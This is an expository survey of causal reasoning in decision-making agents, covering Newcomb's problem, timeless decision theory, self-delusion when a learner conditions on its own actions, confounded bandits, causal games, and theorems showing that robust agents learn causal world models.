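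The method is easier to defend in an everyday case. Suppose a smoker learns from a scan that their lungs are already black, and knows that black lungs stay black, but a published model has a variable only for the future state of the lungs. The smoker can correctly treat the future blackening as an intervention, because its cause lies outside the model and is independent of what the smoker does next.

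### Causation from the agent's standpoint

The philosopher Huw Price would rather change the account of causation than the account of choice. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he starts from Lewis's view that part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it should guide one's degree of belief. Price proposes that part of what makes a relation causal is that believing in it should guide the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. Causal and evidential decision theory would then be the objective and subjective sides of the same thing and couldn't disagree.

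Price also finds a tension in Lewis's own views. Lewis allowed that a trustworthy crystal ball can override a known chance, so if it shows that a fair coin will land heads, you should be confident of heads. Suppose it shows instead that the coin will land heads if you bet on heads, and tails if you bet on tails. This resembles Newcomb's problem, which Price regards as a case where the unusual information depends on the act. Lewis, however, thought that the agent in Newcomb's problem should ignore the connection between the act and the contents of the opaque box, and take both boxes.

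Ned Hall suggested that such evidence always counts towards the chances, so a crystal ball shows that the chances themselves are strange. Price extends this to causation, arguing that in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem the choice does affect the contents of the box, so taking one box is the right choice under both causal and evidential decision theory. In realistic cases like the smoking lesion, he agrees with causal decision theorists and thinks evidentialists should too.

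Price expects the complaint that this only changes the meaning of a word. A graph makes the complaint more specific. Price's view requires an arrow from the choice to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. But if an experimenter the predictor hadn't accounted for forced the agent's hand to take one box, that wouldn't put a million dollars in the box. So the arrow would have to hold for the agent's own choices but not for the experimenter's interference. In Pearl's model, an arrow represents a mechanism that responds the same way no matter who sets the variable. Price can accept this difference, because he wants causation to depend partly on the decision-maker's standpoint, but then his causal relations are not the ones that experiments measure.

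### Setting the act, the decision rule or the computation

So far the agent has been setting an act. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, published in 2010, agents instead reason as if they were setting the output of the computation that produces the act.

An example with two calculators shows why one might add such a variable to a graph. Suppose somebody keys the same long multiplication into both and puts them in separate rooms. A person who knows exactly how each calculator is built and what was keyed in, but hasn't done the multiplication, should expect the two displays to match. Knowing these physical causes would normally block every path between the displays. The remaining correlation comes from the person's uncertainty about a mathematical fact, so Yudkowsky adds a node for that fact with an arrow to each display.

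A predictor who simulates the agent's reasoning is like the second calculator:

choice ← output of the computation → prediction

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" changes both the choice and the prediction, so the agent should take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. In the smoking lesion case, the gene influences the smoker's decision, but the decision does not affect the gene. Setting the output cuts the arrow from the gene, so the agent should smoke, as causal decision theory recommends.

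Under Pearl's rule, an agent should train itself to take one box but take both when the time comes, because its disposition is by then fixed. On Yudkowsky's theory, the agent can treat the result of its computation as unsettled until the computation finishes, even if the predictor ran a copy the day before, because the result of a computation is not tied to a particular time. The advice about training therefore no longer conflicts with the advice about choosing.

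Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli put such theories into a common framework in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). A *mechanised* causal graph gives each ordinary variable a *mechanism node*, which specifies how the variable responds to its parents. For a choice, this node is the agent's decision rule, or policy. Pearl's regime variable is similar when it takes functions as values, but he assumed that it influenced only X. In a mechanised graph, the agent's decision rule may also influence other mechanisms, such as the mechanism of a predictor that has inspected the agent's program.

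The theories then differ in what the agent conditions on or sets:

| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | one box | abstain |
| Set the act | both boxes | smoke |
| Set the decision rule | one box | smoke |

The third row assumes that the predictor responds to the decision rule and that the gene doesn't.

The main objection to Yudkowsky's version is that nobody can set a mathematical fact. If a deterministic program takes both boxes on a given input, it can no more take one box on that input than 7 × 8 can be 54. Overriding a physical mechanism leaves a consistent model of a slightly different world, but changing one truth of arithmetic contradicts others. Someone who supposes that 7 × 8 is 54 must decide whether 14 × 4 is also 54, and the rules of arithmetic don't settle which to choose.

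Defenders reply that the graph represents what the agent is uncertain about. An agent that hasn't finished computing doesn't know the output, so it can consider each possible output without contradicting anything it knows. They can add that ordinary causal decision theory has a similar oddity, since a robot that uses it also considers acts that its program rules out.

The reply answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't settle where the arrows go. If the predictor has inspected the agent's program, the arrow is an ordinary causal one, because a different program would have led to a different prediction. If two programmers independently wrote different code that happens to give the same answers, changing one program wouldn't affect the other, and it is unclear whether the two programs share a node. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented a successor to the theory in 2017, they acknowledged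 that they had no general account of such dependences.

The advice also depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor never simulates anybody and just tests for a gene that inclines people towards one box:

prediction ← gene → output of the computation → choice

Setting the output now has no effect on the prediction, so the theory favours taking both boxes, even if the genetic test is right 99 percent of the time.

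## Agents that learn from their own actions and respond to others

An agent that acts repeatedly must decide what to infer about the world from its past acts, and if it gets this wrong, it may never learn.

Suppose a panel has two buttons, and only one of them works. An expert who knows which one works always presses it. A learner has watched the expert use many such panels, with button 1 working on half of them and button 2 on the other half. The learner now faces a new panel without knowing which button works, so it copies the expert's overall habits and presses button 1 or button 2 with equal probability. It happens to press button 1.

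Whenever the expert pressed button 1, that was the button that worked. If the learner conditions on its own press, it therefore becomes certain that button 1 works, although it chose at random. The graph shows the mistake:

press ← working button → result

press → result

The working button is a confounder. It determined the expert's press but does not influence the learner's. The operation do(press 1) removes the arrow into the press, so the probability that button 1 works stays at 1/2.

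The difference matters most when the press fails. A learner that used do() concludes that button 2 must be the working one. A learner that conditioned on its press had given failure zero probability, so it can't update by Bayes' rule without dividing by zero.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) tell the same story with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They call the error a self-delusion. It can't arise if the learner sees which box holds the prize, because that knowledge blocks the back-door path.

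### An update rule without the agent's own acts

The general rule comes from Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. Their agent faces one of several possible worlds, m, with prior probabilities P(m). For each world, the designer knows how a well-adapted agent would act and what it would observe after each act. Suppose the agent has acted twice (a1 and a2) and made an observation after each act (o1 and o2). Ordinary conditioning gives each world a weight proportional to

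P(m) × P(a1 | m) × P(o1 | m, a1) × P(a2 | m, a1, o1) × P(o2 | m, a1, o1, a2).

But the agent produced a1 and a2 itself, without knowing m. Treating them as interventions deletes their factors, as in the post-intervention formula, which leaves

P(m) × P(o1 | m, a1) × P(o2 | m, a1, o1, a2).

The acts still appear to the right of the bars because what an observation implies depends on what the agent did, but they no longer count as evidence themselves. To choose its next act, the agent picks a world at random according to these weights and acts as an agent well adapted to that world would. Ortega and Braun call this the *Bayesian control rule*. It is a form of Thompson sampling, which dates from the 1930s.

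They derive the rule by looking for the agent whose probabilities differ least, on average, from those of an agent built for the true world. They measure this difference by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' probabilities. The control rule minimises it if past acts count as interventions, and the ordinary Bayesian mixture does if they count as evidence. Which treatment is right therefore depends on the causal assumption that m didn't influence what the agent did, not on the minimisation.

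Ortega and Braun simulated agents that had to learn which of two worlds they were in. In world 0, a well-adapted agent performs act 0 with probability 0.9, and each observation is 0 with probability 0.6. In world 1, the probabilities of 0 and 1 are reversed. The agents were actually in world 0. The agent that followed the control rule always learned to behave as it should there. The agent that conditioned on its acts did so in some runs, but in others it became convinced that it was in world 1 and stayed convinced.

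Performing act 1 once multiplies the conditioning agent's odds on world 1 by nine, while observing a 0 divides them by only 1.5, so it would take six such observations to outweigh a single act. Once the agent leans towards world 1, it also performs act 1 more often and treats each performance as further evidence for world 1.

The control rule doesn't always converge either. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that it converges under two conditions, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness is related to the idea that early events shouldn't have permanent effects. Consistency requires that the same policy be right in any two worlds the agent can't tell apart.

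Even when the rule converges, it may not be the best way to learn. If the panel had a third button that only lit up the working one, an expert who already knew which button worked would never press it, so neither would an agent that only does what some expert would do. An agent that maximised its expected utility over several presses might well press it first. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that their problem differs from the usual one of maximising expected utility.

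Engineers who build controllers mostly avoid self-delusion without thinking about it. Ortega and colleagues explain that these engineers treat an act much as Dawid treats a regime, as a label without a probability of its own. Self-delusion becomes a danger when someone builds a single probability model of both acts and observations and then uses it to act.

### Imitating an expert from records

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, and most language models begin their training this way. If the sequences record an expert's actions and their results, it is tempting to let the model act by sampling from its predictions of what the expert would do next.

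Ortega and colleagues tested this on a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The best of the five machines pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best.

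Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 0.2 to 0.08. If it counts the choice as evidence, the choice also multiplies the odds by six, and the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss.

The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The imitator that conditioned on its choices settled on the best machine in one run and on inferior machines in the other two. In one of those two runs, it chose the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. The imitator that intervened tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly choosing the best one.

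The same reasoning applies to conversation. Much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who had information the models lack, so a confident statement in that text is evidence that the statement is true, but a confident statement the model generates itself is not. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers because it still treats its own first answer as evidence. They add that training a model on large amounts of its own text would confirm its errors in the same way.

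Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a change to the training that they call *counterfactual teaching*. On each practice task, the expert knows the hidden facts and the learner doesn't. The learner predicts the expert's next act, then samples an act of its own, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training procedure penalises the learner according to how unlikely it thought that act was. Across the practice tasks, the learner's own acts have no connection with the hidden facts, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts. For observations, the learner predicts what comes next and receives a penalty for bad predictions.

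This requires an expert who is available during training. Records of the expert's actions are not enough, because once the learner acts differently from the expert, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the learner's action can't reliably fill the gap, because it may come from a task with different hidden facts.

More records don't solve the problem. On the two-button panels, the expert presses each button half the time and always succeeds. The records would look the same if both buttons always worked and the expert chose between them at random. The probability of success under do(press 1) is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Learning from the records therefore requires an assumption about what the expert knew. *Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) presents a method for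 bandit problems that represents the hidden facts by a finite number of states and gives a probability distribution over each effect. On the button records, such a distribution would still depend on the prior.

Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion does little harm when the observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. Their warning also applies most directly to models that only imitate. Developers now also train language models by trial and error, rewarding them for results on tasks. In this training, a model's own mistakes affect its reward, so it has a chance to learn that its earlier statements are poor evidence.

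### When an inclination is evidence

The button-presser's choice was uninformative because a random number determined it. People's choices usually have causes, and those causes may also affect the outcome. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows that in such cases an agent can learn something from what it is inclined to do, while still treating what it does as an intervention.

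Their example is a dishonest casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and its machines use sensors to adjust their chances of paying out. The four situations are equally likely:

| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's inclination | Chance that M1 pays | Chance that M2 pays |
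|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 percent of the time on either machine, since (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. The law requires a rate of at least 30 percent. Inspectors check this by assigning players to machines at random, and they find that M1 pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30 of the time, as does M2. The casino therefore passes the test, although its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

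Neither figure helps a gambler choose, because the machines tie on both. But a gambler who feels drawn to M1 must be in the first or last row, where M2 pays 0.50 or 0.40. One who feels drawn to M2 must be in one of the middle rows, where M1 pays the same amounts. Going against the inclination therefore wins 45 percent of the time:

| Way of choosing | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 0.15 |
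| Choose at random | 0.30 |
| Go against the inclination | 0.45 |

Even a gambler who knew the state of the lights and their own sobriety could do no better, because going against the inclination picks the better machine in every row.

A gambler could work out the 0.45 without seeing the casino's table. Half the players whom the inspectors send to M2 would have chosen it anyway, and they win at the ordinary rate of 0.15. If q is the rate for the other half, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. With more than two machines, this calculation has too many unknowns, so the agent has to experiment. It pauses before acting, notes which machine it is inclined to choose, and tries different machines for each inclination.

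Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe the comparison as a counterfactual one, which asks whether somebody who is about to play M1 would do better by playing M2. They call their rule the *regret decision criterion*. It also fits Pearl's rule for choosing, if the agent treats its inclination as an observation. Drinking and the machines' lights influence both the inclination and the payout, so the inclination is evidence about the machines even though the act is an intervention.

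In a second example, the two machines do not tie. M1 wins more often when gamblers choose for themselves (40 percent against 15 percent), while M2 wins more often in a randomised trial (37.5 percent against 35 percent). Gamblers again do best by playing the machine they are not drawn to. This wins 60 percent of the time for those drawn to M1 and 30 percent for those drawn to M2, or 45 percent overall. Always playing M2, which did better in the trial, wins 37.5 percent.

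In simulations of 1,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times in the first casino than a player who always chose the better machine, which is no better than choosing by coin toss. A version that took the inclination into account fell short by only about 11 wins, and one that also started from the records of ordinary gamblers fell short by about 1.

A learner can look for signs of such a hidden influence. In the casino, the gap between 0.15 and 0.30 reveals it. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) gives a general test. If seeing and doing still differ for two variables when the learner fixes suitable other variables from outside, the two have a hidden common cause. The paper also proves the converse, that a hidden common cause produces such a difference, under an assumption that excludes coincidences like the one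 in the example of mild, moderate and severe illness.

The casino's machines respond to the gamblers' moods but not to their strategies. If enough people began to play against their inclinations, the owners would notice and reprogram the machines, and the figure of 0.45 would no longer hold.

### Interventions that other agents notice

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal graphs to situations where several agents respond to one another. Its *causal games* have ordinary variables, decisions and utilities, and each decision has a mechanism node that holds the agent's decision rule. Arrows between these nodes show what each rule depends on. An intervention can happen before the agents choose their rules, so that they take it into account, or afterwards, when they can no longer adjust.

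In their example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system decides whether to offer the worker a job based only on whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and teaches nothing that matters to the firm. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

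Suppose each side does the best it can given the other's rule. Such a pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium, and the game has three kinds:

- **Nobody studies.** The firm hires workers without degrees. It never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- **Some study.** Half the hard workers go to university and no lazy ones do. The firm hires all graduates and 80 percent of the others. The worker's expected utility is 4.
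- **Everybody studies.** The firm hires graduates and would hire at most 60 percent of anyone else. The worker's expected utility is 3.5.

In the middle case, seeing and doing differ in the usual way. If we observe that a worker went to university, the worker must be hard-working and so has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4. If someone forces a worker to go, the worker may be lazy, so the expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

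Now suppose the government sends half of all workers to university by lottery and keeps the other half out. If the firm learns of the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it knows that a degree is unrelated to whether a worker is lazy. Hiring a random worker gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires everybody. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

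If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it continues to use its old rule. The results then depend on which equilibrium it was in:

| Expected utility of the worker | Nobody studied before | Some studied before | Everybody studied before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Secret lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Announced lottery | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Everybody secretly sent to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
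| Everybody openly sent to university | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The ranges come from rules that the firm never had to use. If nobody went to university, for instance, the firm might have had a rule of rejecting all graduates. That rule would be disastrous for workers the government then sent to university.

The secret lottery is an ordinary intervention in Pearl's sense, because it replaces the worker's mechanism and leaves the firm's alone. The announced lottery also changes the firm's mechanism, which breaks Pearl's convention that the regime variable has only one arrow out of it. A researcher who predicted the effect of the announcement from the firm's past behaviour would therefore get it wrong. Hammond and colleagues repair the model by intervening on the worker's *decision rule* and letting the firm's rule respond. The firm's rule can respond only if the firm knows about the intervention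 when it chooses the rule, whatever the order of the moves.

This approach requires an assumption about how agents choose. Here each side plays a best response and knows the other numbers in the game. Hammond and colleagues allow other assumptions, such as agents who accept a nearly best result. If there are several equilibria, a causal question has a set of answers, but one can still ask whether an intervention would help in every equilibrium. The announced lottery wouldn't, because it makes the worker worse off if nobody studied before and better off otherwise.

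### What an adaptable agent must know

The firm did well under the announced lottery because it could work out what a degree would mean once the lottery replaced the worker's choice. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that adapts this well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to.

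The agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision. Its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what the change was, but the agent gets no chance to practise. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are setting a variable to a constant, adding 2 to it, or switching yes and no. The changes also include random mixtures of local interventions, such as "set X to 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise set Y to 0".

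If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never sees. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends. This is true of forecasting or diagnosis, but not of steering a robot.
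- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only how much the outcome varies and not its average, it may never affect the best decision.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's decisions

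The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. In the weather example from the beginning, suppose an agent decides, without looking at the barometer, whether to close the shutters. Closing them is better by 3 if a storm comes and worse by 1 if it doesn't. An observer knows these utilities but doesn't know s, the probability of a storm when somebody forces the pressure low.

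The observer offers the agent a mixture. With probability q, somebody will force the pressure low, and otherwise somebody will prevent the storm altogether. A storm then has probability q × s, so closing the shutters has an expected advantage of

3 × q × s − (1 − q × s) = 4 × q × s − 1.

The agent should close them once q is above 1 / (4s). If the observer raises q gradually and sees the agent switch at 0.3125, then s must be 1 / (4 × 0.3125) = 0.8, which is correct.

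The same method can find the direction of the arrows. If somebody sets the barometer's needle low instead, an agent that understands barometers expects a storm with probability 0.31 and switches at about 0.81. An agent that believes the needle drives the pressure expects a storm with probability 0.72 and switches at about 0.35. The agent's decisions therefore distinguish two graphs that fit the same observations.

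In general, the proof proceeds one variable at a time, with interventions holding all the others fixed. The variable then depends only on its parents, which are the variables whose settings change its probabilities. The observer starts from the direct causes of the utility and works back to more distant ones.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allow the agent's expected utility to fall short of the maximum by up to δ. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is 0.1 in the shutters example, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.28 and q = 0.34, so the observer could conclude only that s is roughly between 0.73 and 0.89. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated environments, the reconstructed graphs became less accurate as δ increased.

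Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any of these changes, and for any other utility function that depends on the same variables.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem is about what information the agent's policy contains, not how the agent works internally. A huge table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy it, although nothing in the table would look like a causal graph. Richens and Everitt say that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is a weaker claim than saying that the agent reasons with one.

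The demand for robustness is also very strong, because the agent must respond well to changes in every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and to every mixture of those changes. An agent that has to choose the best action after each possible intervention is in effect answering many causal questions, so it isn't surprising that it needs causal knowledge. It is less obvious that choices aimed at a single utility are enough to recover the rest of the causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the model.

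The result implies that an agent trained only by watching an untouched barometer can't be robust to someone pushing the needle, unless it has further information or makes a lucky assumption. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

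Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Richens and Everitt had predicted that their theorem would extend to decisions that affect the environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), makes this extension. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues assume that an agent can achieve many different goals, rather than that it is robust to changes. They show that an agent that can reliably carry out a wide range of tasks with several steps must have learned to predict what its actions do, and that one can recover these predictions from its choices. Such an agent knows P(next state | state, do(action)), which is less than a full causal graph because it need not include how the parts of the environment affect one another.
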